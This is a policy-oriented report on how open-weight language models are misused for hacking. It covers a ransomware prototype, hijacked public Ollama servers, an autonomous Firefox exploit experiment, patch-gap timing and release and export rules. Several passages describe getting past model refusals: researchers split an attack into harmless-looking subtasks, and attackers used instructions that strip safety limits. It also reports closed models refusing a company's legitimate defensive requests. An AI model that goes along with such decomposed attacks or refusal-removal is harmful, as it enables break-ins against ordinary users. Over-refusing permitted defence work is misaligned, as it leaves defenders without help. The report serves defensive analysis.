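*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using open models. Cloud providers block requests related to ransomware, and may revoke the customer's key or suspend the account. With downloaded weights, anyone with ordinary hardware can repeat the attack without depending on another company. The researchers therefore expected a provider's controls to hinder them.

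The researchers tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred others. On average, gpt-oss-20b identified 63% of the sensitive files and gpt-oss-120b identified 69%. The researchers split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, so the model never received the whole plan. They used no special tricks to overcome refusals.

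The larger model still often refused to read the sensitive files. It completed that step in 10% to 40% of runs, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller one. OpenAI saw no refusals when it tested gpt-oss-120b on hacking contests, so the model may be more likely to refuse tasks involving private data than hacking puzzles. But a refusal at this step didn't end the attack, and both models wrote a ransom note in every run.

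The experiment started after the attacker had got into the computer. It also did not cover evading security software or spreading to other machines, which are large parts of many real attacks.

ESET described the model as running locally, and SecurityWeek judged that an attack would need conditions unlikely in typical networks. Few victims have Ollama and a 14 GB model installed. But in the university's tests, the model ran on a separate machine, which the prototype contacted over a local network. A criminal could do the same over the internet if the infected computer could reach the criminal's server.

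The table compares who could act against LameHug with who could act against a criminal who copied PromptLock's design and used their own server.

| | LameHug | A copy of PromptLock |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Alibaba could not see or block requests | OpenAI could not see or block requests |
| Hosting company | Could revoke keys and block the fixed requests | None, unless the criminal rents the server |
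| Model repository | Could delete the page, but not existing copies | Could delete the page, but not existing copies |
| Network defender | Could block or investigate traffic to Hugging Face | Could block the server's address once someone identified it |
| Police | Could ask the host for account records | Would have to find the server and seize it |

If the criminal rents the server, the cloud company can end the rental after a complaint, but it may not know what the model is doing until then. A machine in the criminal's home is much harder to stop. Criminals can also use a stranger's server, which costs them nothing and points investigators towards the wrong person.

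### Servers open to anyone

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owner can change one setting to let other machines connect. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone can then use a server that is reachable from the internet.

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to count such servers over 293 days of scans. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China.

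Only some of the servers in this total were online at any one time. The scans found 36% of them only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about three quarters of all observations. A criminal who needed a dependable model would look for one of these servers.

Over 48% of the servers advertised that they could use tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when a server also lacks proper access controls, because a stranger might get it to run commands or reveal private data. The survey doesn't show how often that could happen, because the scans could not detect how many servers had a harness connected to run the tools. But an attacker can supply their own harness, and then they only need the server's model to write usable tool requests.

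Most of these servers were probably too weak for difficult attacks. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3. At least 201 servers had standing instructions that removed the model's safety limits, and SentinelLABS expects the true number to be higher.

Responsibility for these servers is hard to assign. The owner made the mistake, but may not know that anyone else is using the machine. Meta, Alibaba and Google, which developed the most common models, chose to publish the weights but cannot switch off the servers. A cloud company can disconnect a machine in its own data centre, but there is often no one who can do the same for a machine on a home connection. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of the servers.

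Ollama's developers could reduce the problem by requiring a password whenever an owner opens a server to the internet. Some owners would never install the update and others would turn the password off, but the requirement would still protect people who did not intend to run a public service.

### Hijacked servers in 2026

Security companies have since watched people use open servers for hacking. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how someone began using an Ollama server that the security company Sysdig could monitor on June 12, 2026. The server supplied the model for an automated tool that looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tried to break in. The tool sent its instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how it was designed and watch its developer improve it during the day.

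The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight, including small DeepSeek and Qwen models and a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed. The other three were closed models that Ollama cannot run, which suggests the developer built the tool to work with paid services too. All the targets were practice systems on private networks. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission is illegal.

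Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, another security research group, caught three people using decoy servers it had left open to attract intruders. One directed an attack agent at a real French auction site, and Zenity blocked the attempt before the agent could finish. Another connected a set of 150 hacking tools but gave the model no target.

The third person used OpenAI's Codex harness with instructions meant to suppress refusals, and sent only test messages. Codex attached details of the user's project to the requests, which led Zenity to a GitHub account that probably belonged to that person. A harness can therefore help identify a user even when its developer has no control over the model, although a careful criminal would choose a harness that sends less information.

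Sysdig and Zenity could read these requests because they were watching the servers. Clark points out that a typical owner would notice only a busier machine and an open connection.

### Confirmed attacks, demonstrations and sales claims

Criminals have also misused closed models, and some of those cases are more serious than anything researchers have confirmed about LameHug. Infosecurity Magazine summarises a report by Anthropic on an extortion operation that used Claude to make tactical decisions and write ransom demands tailored to each victim. Another criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out much of a hacking campaign.

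Some malware calls closed models the way LameHug called Qwen. PolySwarm describes PromptFlux, a program that contained keys for Google's Gemini and used the model to disguise its code. MalTerminal called GPT-4 to write ransomware, but The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack.

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, open | Hosting service | Attackers sent it to Ukrainian officials, possibly as a trial |
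| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss, open | Researchers' server | University demonstration |
| Agent aimed at French site, 2026 | Not named | Decoy server | Real target, attempt blocked |
| Automated attack tool, 2026 | Several small models, open | Exposed server | Practice targets only |
| MalTerminal, found in 2025 | GPT-4, closed | OpenAI's service | File found, no known attack |
| Extortion operation, 2025 | Claude, closed | Anthropic's service | Confirmed criminal use |

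Sellers' claims are weaker evidence than any of these cases. An advertisement for a chatbot that will help with any attack doesn't prove which model the chatbot uses or that it works as promised. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, which confirms that such models exist but not that anyone has used them against a victim.

Among the open-weight cases in the table, only LameHug involved a named model and real targets, and its model ran on a hosting service. None of the cases shows a self-hosted open-weight model harming a real victim. All of them predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which laboratory results suggest would be much more useful to an attacker than the small models on most open servers.

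### Why self-hosted misuse is easy to miss

Closed models may have more documented misuse partly because their providers keep better records. Anthropic can examine activity on its service and link it to an account. When a criminal self-hosts a model, the only logs may be on the criminal's machine. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often struggle to track how people use open-weight models, whether for good or harm.

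Some methods of finding AI-powered malware also work better when the malware calls a hosted model. SentinelLABS researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads and found more than 7,000 files containing access keys for AI services, according to their report *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers found MalTerminal by also searching for built-in requests to a model.

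A program that calls a criminal's own Ollama server doesn't need a key, so the search for keys would miss it, though the search for built-in requests might still find it. If the criminal uses a local model to write ordinary malware, the finished program contains neither keys nor requests, and investigators may have no way to tell that the criminal used one.

Victims may also see an AI agent's actions without learning which model produced them. Clark describes an attack that Sysdig documented in May 2026, in which an agent exploited a software flaw and reached an internal database in four steps. The model ran somewhere Sysdig could not observe, so the available evidence doesn't show whether it was open-weight or closed.

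Suppose criminals use self-hosted models in 100 attacks, and investigators have a 1% chance of identifying the model in each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody reports a single case is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If a hosted provider catches half of 100 attacks run through its service, it will have about 50 cases to report, while 100 similar attacks using self-hosted models might leave no record. These numbers are invented, but they show how equal amounts of misuse could produce very different records. A record with no self-hosted cases is also what we'd expect if no such attacks had happened.

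Criminals may have good reasons not to self-host. The strongest closed models are still more capable, and a hosting service saves them from buying and maintaining hardware. If CERT-UA's attribution is right, even APT28 chose a hosting service for LameHug. Security companies that sell protection from AI attacks also have an incentive to publicise the cases they find, which may make this kind of malware seem more common than it is.

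Decoy servers provide some direct evidence, because researchers can read the requests and often see the intended target. But they only attract people who want to use somebody else's machine, so a criminal who can run the model on their own hardware has no reason to use one.

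## Epoch AI's Firefox test: whether attackers or defenders gain first

The malware cases mostly involved models that were too weak for difficult attacks. In autumn 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a much stronger model, on a hard target, the Firefox web browser, which has about 200 million users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. It started from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in the browser's source code but had not yet delivered to users.

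The patch gap is the time between a fix being published and reaching users. The changed code shows where the flaw was, so anyone who reads it can attack people who still have the old version. Defenders who get a capable model before attackers do can use the head start to look for flaws, but the head start helps only if the fixes reach users in time.

### How GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox

Mozilla describes its security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For each version, Epoch's staff gave GLM-5.3 a copy of the browser, some simple tools and the information that was public on the release day. They told it to look for fixes that the released version lacked, then left it to work alone. The model worked out which changes concerned security, chose which flaws to use and built a web page that could read a file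 on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. A real attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model had up to 48 hours for each version and that its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline test environment and running early trials. The six attacks account for about $6,000 of that. An attacker starting from nothing would pay some of the total cost once, and then about $1,000 for each new version.

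Epoch designed the test to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but didn't state in its summary how much security experience the staff had. Preparing the environment and checking the results probably took skills that a beginner lacks, so the experiment is better evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do once someone has set up the task than of what a novice could do with $1,000.

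Firefox has several layers of protection, so the attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, two days before Epoch released its full report. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Their attempts on Google Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. They don't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might succeed.

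Anthropic's researchers got a similar result with GLM-5.3 using a different set-up, though they worked alongside the model. Kumari reports that in one session the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that also read files from a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it is better than closed models at building Firefox exploits. Anthropic had earlier tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight. Anthropic counted each patch separately, whereas GLM-5.3 could search all the fixes missing from a version and needed only one that worked with its other flaw.

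Epoch used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.AI's. The providers had the technical ability to stop the work, but none refused a request, and no safeguards were triggered. Epoch's staff had truthfully described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could give the same description.

### What a real attacker would still need

The experiment ended when the page read a file in a test environment. A criminal who wanted to profit from the attack would also need:

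- **Visitors.** Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the exploit is only one step, because the attacker also has to put the page where Firefox users will open it.
- **Another unpublished flaw.** Mozilla has fixed the one that Epoch's attacks relied on.
- **A test environment.** The attacker has to check that the attack works before trying it on people.
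- **Speed.** Each update can close one of the flaws, so the attacker has to find victims before they install it.
- **A use for the files.** A stolen password or cookie is worth something only if it still opens an account.

Established criminal groups already know how to attract victims and sell stolen data, so the exploit may have been the hardest part for them to obtain. Someone without that experience would gain less from the same model.

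### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Suppose a company gives defenders early access to a closed model, an arrangement known as gated access. On day 0 the model finds a flaw in software that runs online shops. The maintainers take 30 days to confirm the flaw, write a fix and add it to the public code, and they ship the update two weeks later. Those figures are invented, but there is a measured one for the next step. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which the median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Counting the 43 days from the update, and assuming that an equally capable open model arrives after four months, gives this order of events:

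| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The gated model finds the flaw |
| 30 | The maintainers publish the fix in the source code |
| 44 | The update ships |
| 87 | Half the companies have installed it |
| 120 | Anyone can download a comparable open model |

The median company's patch gap runs from day 30 to day 87, so half of companies have patched the flaw at least 33 days before the open model arrives on day 120. Some of the others will still have the flaw when it arrives.

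The model found this flaw on the first day. If every later one also takes 87 days to deal with, then

last day to find a flaw in time = lag of open models − 87 days.

A lag of four months, or 120 days, leaves 33 days of useful searching time. Seven months leaves 123 days, and ten months leaves 213. Shortening the lag from ten months to four, or by 60%, cuts the useful searching time by about 85%, because the repairs still take just as long.

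Installation takes about half of the 87 days. The blogger jyn similarly argues in *a year to fix security* that advanced models can find and fix flaws faster than people, but that getting the fixes installed remains hard. Better models for defenders won't help much with installation.

Once a capable open model is available, every new fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit, as Epoch's tests suggest, the median company in the example is then exposed for 55 days. Even a company that installs the update on the day it ships is exposed for 12 days, because the fix had already been public for two weeks.

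Browsers do better than this, partly because many update themselves. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so a published fix need not wait more than about seven days for the next release. The model in Epoch's test could still have an attack ready up to five days before that release. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping updates even faster and keeping security fixes private until they are ready to deploy.

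Mozilla explained its response on October 29. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to publish some fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that an attacker is less likely to learn of flaws in two successive layers at once. It already keeps some tests private until users have the update, because a test can reveal what triggers a flaw. Both measures would make attacks like Epoch's harder without ending public development of the browser.

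Keeping all source code secret protects software less than it once did. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes the research team as saying that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Epoch hasn't tested whether open models can build exploits without source code.

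### How much time gating buys

The four-month lag in the example is close to the lowest recent estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag by finding the closed model that scored about as well as a given open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, but it treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

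| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Epoch's general figure averages many kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about hacking in particular. It also doesn't show the gap closing, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than before, but its newer range overlaps the older one.

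AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. It warned that the GLM-5.2 result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump in April. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on one exploit benchmark. A defender planning repairs should probably assume the shorter end of the range, since finishing late would do much more harm than finishing early.

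People who run open models on modest hardware are further behind the frontier than those who use hosted services. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* describes a Mozilla report that found a gap of 4.4 months for models running on hosted services. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. The larger gap delays attackers who want to avoid hosts altogether, but small security teams that want to keep their code private face the same limit.

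### Why defenders want the weights

Security teams get the same benefits from self-hosting as other programmers. They can keep unpublished code in house and, as AISI notes, no provider can change or retire the model.

Cost matters because a search for flaws can take thousands of attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was far larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. For the price of one task with Opus 4.5, a volunteer maintainer or an attacker could attempt about 45 with V4-Pro. These are advertised prices for hosted models, so self-hosting may cost more or less.

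Closed models may also refuse legitimate work. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The company used Z.AI's GLM for its defence instead.

A defender who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain more about hidden limits, where a closed model stops doing a security task well without explanation. They work at Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, and sometimes found that an older version of a closed model did better than its successor. The cause could be a hidden safeguard or a worse model, and an outside user can't easily tell which.

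Hacktron tested whether open models could replace closed ones in its work by running eight models on the same web application with the same harness. It used 15 flaws that the maintainers had fixed after the models' stated training cutoffs, and gave the agents no internet access. The company concluded that open models still trail the best closed ones, but by a small and shrinking margin. The test covered one small application and one company's harness, so other security teams would need to run their own comparison.

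### What gated access adds

The strongest evidence for gated access comes from programmes that let defenders use the best models first. In March 2026, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks, in a project with Mozilla. An open model that performed similarly on AISI's short tasks appeared about three months later. Defenders in Project Glasswing then used Mythos Preview to find thousands more flaws in other critical software. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

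OpenAI later gave a few security specialists its GPT-6 Cyber model. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the model found 81 new flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated critical. Mozilla had already checked the code with several generations of advanced models. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research tool.

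Each stronger model therefore seems to find flaws that the last one missed. This favours gating, because defenders can repair those flaws before attackers get a model able to find them. But weaker models can find flaws that stronger ones overlooked. The unpublished flaw in Epoch's attacks was in Firefox in October, months after Mozilla had begun checking the code with Claude. The earlier models may have missed it, or it may have been added later.

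People also have to deal with everything the models find. According to Clubic, OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical flaws with suggested fixes and was still working on the rest. It also sent Mozilla suggested fixes. Without such fixes, volunteers would take a long time to work through a list of 588 previously unknown flaws, and anyone who obtained the list before they finished could choose from many possible attacks.

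Gating does less against ordinary crime. A Lawfare article describes an attacker who gave vague instructions and left most of the technical work to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It argues that the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. The article doesn't test that claim, but withholding the best model from the public wouldn't prevent the many break-ins that use known flaws on computers whose owners haven't updated them.

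Epoch takes no position on whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Its experiment measured how quickly a model could build an attack, but which side gains more also depends on how many people try to build one and how quickly everyone else updates their software.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that the release would have sped up what was already happening. He cited GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, and noted little public sign of change more than a month after its weights came out.

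Lambert was responding to alarming predictions. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic was more cautious, writing that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thinks such language persuaded the public and the US government that the model was a weapon.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 has a weakness, because defenders had months to make repairs before its weights came out. If Mythos's weights had been released in April, attackers and defenders would have started using it at the same time. When GLM-5.3's weights appeared in late August, defenders had already been using Mythos for more than four months. A quiet September may therefore mean that gating worked, not that it was unnecessary. Wiblin's prediction has the same problem, since nobody leaked Mythos and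 later events can't show what a leak would have done.

Lambert also wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures", which is too strong. The exploit benchmark supports him, but Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so those models date from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. A month is also a short time to look for harm, because the median company takes longer than that to install a critical fix and self-hosted misuse often leaves no public record.

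### "Black October" and Lambert's revision

Within weeks, a wave of critical flaws that people began to call "Black October" became public. It included flaws in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code, and PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the web programming language PHP. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities From Months to Days*, PHP2Shell could affect nearly 70% of websites. The code had been vulnerable for more than ten years, and a single researcher using AI found the problem in a week.

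On October 17, a cloud company detected someone trying to exploit PHP2Shell. PHP's developers released the fix on October 21, so at least one attacker had a four-day head start. More attacks followed within hours of the fix. Installing the fix faster could have limited those later attacks but not the first attempt.

Lambert returned to his argument on October 30. He still largely stood by it but said he was nervous, and he conceded he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He had come to expect an expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He said technology companies were having to work much harder but public infrastructure was not failing, and he took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was coping.

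This claim is narrower than the original and easier to test. He also concedes a good deal to his critics by making it, since an industry-wide emergency does real harm even if the power stays on. Lambert cites another security incident, at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but gives it little weight because thieves were robbing such companies long before these models existed.

The October events are weak evidence about open weights in either direction. The Costa Rica News says that "advanced AI models" helped to uncover PHP2Shell but doesn't name them or say what the attackers used. When Lambert introduces the GitLab flaws and the Binance incident, he doesn't connect them to a particular model. The events came about two months after GLM-5.3's weights were released, which fits equally well with open models having played a part and with defenders using closed models to find and report old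 flaws.

A clearer link to self-hosted models appeared in November. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google found an attack program on an exposed server. The program compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that hadn't updated, without a person approving each step. It used several language models, including some on the operator's own computers. The server also held data stolen from victims.

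Those local models were almost certainly open-weight, because developers of closed models don't release their files. This case is therefore stronger evidence of real harm than the earlier cases of AI-powered malware, although the newspaper's account doesn't show which model wrote which attack or how much the local ones contributed. If the operator also used hosted models, their providers could close the accounts, but the program could keep running on the local ones.

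## Release rules: the Z.AI framework and the law in China, the EU and the US

Z.AI and Moonshot made their own decisions about how long to hold back GLM-5.3 and what to filter out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, respectively. A less careful company could have published a similar model with no delay or filter. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework meant to give developers a common way to make these decisions. The framework is voluntary, but governments can penalize developers who break their rules. By December 2026, China, the EU and California all had rules in force that could apply to a release of weights, although the best-known Chinese rules were still a draft.

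### Four dimensions and four levels of actor

Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for the few models near the frontier in abilities that could do serious harm. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because the team found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

The outer limits come from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes in fields such as cyber offence and biology, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. To judge how close a release comes to them, a developer considers four dimensions:

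| Dimension | What the developer considers | Example for a coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people will run the model, and who can supervise it | A host that checks requests, or a machine at home |
| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm | A thief, or a company that weakens the refusals by accident |
| Enabling capability (C) | What the model makes possible without added safeguards | Turning a published fix into an exploit |
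| Societal resilience (R) | How well a society can withstand and recover from the harm | How quickly companies install updates |

E, T and C determine how much risk the release creates, and R determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together "outpace" R. The framework gives the four factors no units or weights.

For the threat source, the framework distinguishes four levels of actor:

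| Actor | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model in existing programs and copy published tricks for avoiding refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build their own agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Use skills, private data and computing comparable to the developer's own |

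Ordinary users matter even when a model is too large for them to fine-tune, because they can download a version that a professional team has altered.

### Why open weights get a lower threshold

A company that hosts a model can refuse access to some of these actors and monitor the rest. If it publishes the weights, actors at all four levels can use the model, and the company cannot revoke their access later. Under the framework, a developer can assess a hosted model as it will run, with its filters and monitoring in place, but should assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do.

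The framework gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a company treats a hosted model as dangerous once it scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking test, and suppose fine-tuning could add 15 points. An open model that scores 45 at release could then reach 60, so 45 becomes the limit. The company also loses monitoring and account checks when it releases the weights, which is a reason to lower the limit further, perhaps by 10 points to 35. If the company has already fine-tuned the model and measured the worst case, it should compare that score with 50, which is 60 minus the 10 points for lost monitoring and account checks. Using 35 would count the effect of fine-tuning twice.

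The allowance for lost safeguards may also have to grow over time. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous ability increases when its safeguards are removed. But they also think thresholds for open models could rise if the community gets better at finding threats.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is "broadly acceptable" even from versions that others have altered for harm.
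- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions. The developer might offer the model through its own service, or give the weights to approved researchers, while it continues testing.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the framework can only point to responses by hosts, defenders and others.

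### GLM-5.3 in the framework

GLM-5.3 is a good model to try this on, since one of the framework's two publishers built it.

Z.AI's model was highly capable for an open model, though it was better at individual exploits than at whole attacks. Z.AI has not published the worst-case test that its own framework calls for, so outsiders know roughly how capable the released version is but not how much more capable others could make it.

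All four levels of actor could use the model. Ordinary users could reach it through a host and easily get past its refusals. The full model was too large for most people's hardware but not for a professional team's. The deployment environment therefore ranged from hosts that could monitor their customers to private servers that nobody could monitor. Resilience also varied, since many browsers update themselves within days while many companies take weeks to patch a critical flaw.

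This suggests that GLM-5.3 was in at least the yellow zone. Z.AI's two-week delay fits the treatment for that zone, and Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a well-structured release. But the yellow-zone restrictions no longer applied once the weights became public at the end of the two weeks, so under the framework the model should have reached green by then. That would mean that even maliciously altered copies posed an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone the model was in, and Z.AI has not published evidence that would settle it.

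Someone else could use the same framework and choose green from the start. Tse and colleagues advise only light checks for models "well below" the closed frontier and standard tests for those level with it. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, and it is unclear from the framework whether that gap counts as "well below".

### What the developer still has to judge

Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, without a separate test for each. OpenAI gave METR much the same answer when METR asked what counted as High. This method can account for unusual facts, but two honest developers can reach different conclusions about the same model, and a less honest one can choose its conclusion before assessing the model.

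Resilience is especially hard to judge. The framework refers to the society that receives the model, but people in every country can download it. A bank with a security team and a rural clinic with one part-time technician get the same release on the same day. If the developer relies on average resilience, it accepts more risk for the clinic than the clinic could bear.

The framework is more definite about when to test again. A developer should repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release method. Tests repeated under this rule would have detected the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Developers should also check periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up, because judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the total.

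The document contains recommendations, and even Z.AI makes no binding promise in it. No outside body checks whether developers follow the recommendations.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The list includes 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the ban would cover AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities would need an export licence once they pass certain benchmarks.

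Under the draft, a coding model's weights and other core technology could also need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: it took at least 10^26 operations to train, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't name a ranking, and that a model can make the top ten for usage or safety as well as performance. A popular but fairly weak model might therefore qualify.

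The draft would also restrict models based on their training data. Companies could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". According to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from a Beijing law firm, the entry for important data exempts models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if they also meet several safety conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies the size limit to models trained on important data, but both law firms list model size and important data as separate grounds.

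### Whether publishing weights is an export

Under the draft, open-sourcing a covered model would apparently count as an export. In answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. It lists open-sourcing among the exports that would get an automatic licence, so companies could go ahead almost as soon as they file. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. A developer would therefore file before publishing a covered model, and people who downloaded it later would need no permission.

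The same model can fall under different rules depending on how customers get it:

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or web service | Outside the controls |
| Compact version on the customer's device | Outside the controls |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export, even if the company keeps the intellectual property |
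| Weights published for everyone | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

So a company that gives its weights to one known customer could face a fuller review than one that releases them to everyone. This makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse but more as industrial policy, since the ministry also says it wants to support open-source AI.

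Akin describes the automatic licence only for restricted technologies. If a model met the conditions for the malware ban, its developer probably could not publish it unless the weights were published before the ban took effect. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush releases before the final rule.

The ministries took comments until November 15. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

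### The Chinese duties that already apply

One part of the October announcement, which took effect at once, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement lasts until the final list comes into force. It covers sales of the technology, permission to use it abroad, and a change to a foreign owner, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by selling itself to an American company. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

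IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's account, which reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This took less than a week, which suggests that registration is quick and that, for now, it informs the government more than it stops anything. Moonshot presumably had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it in November, because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters.

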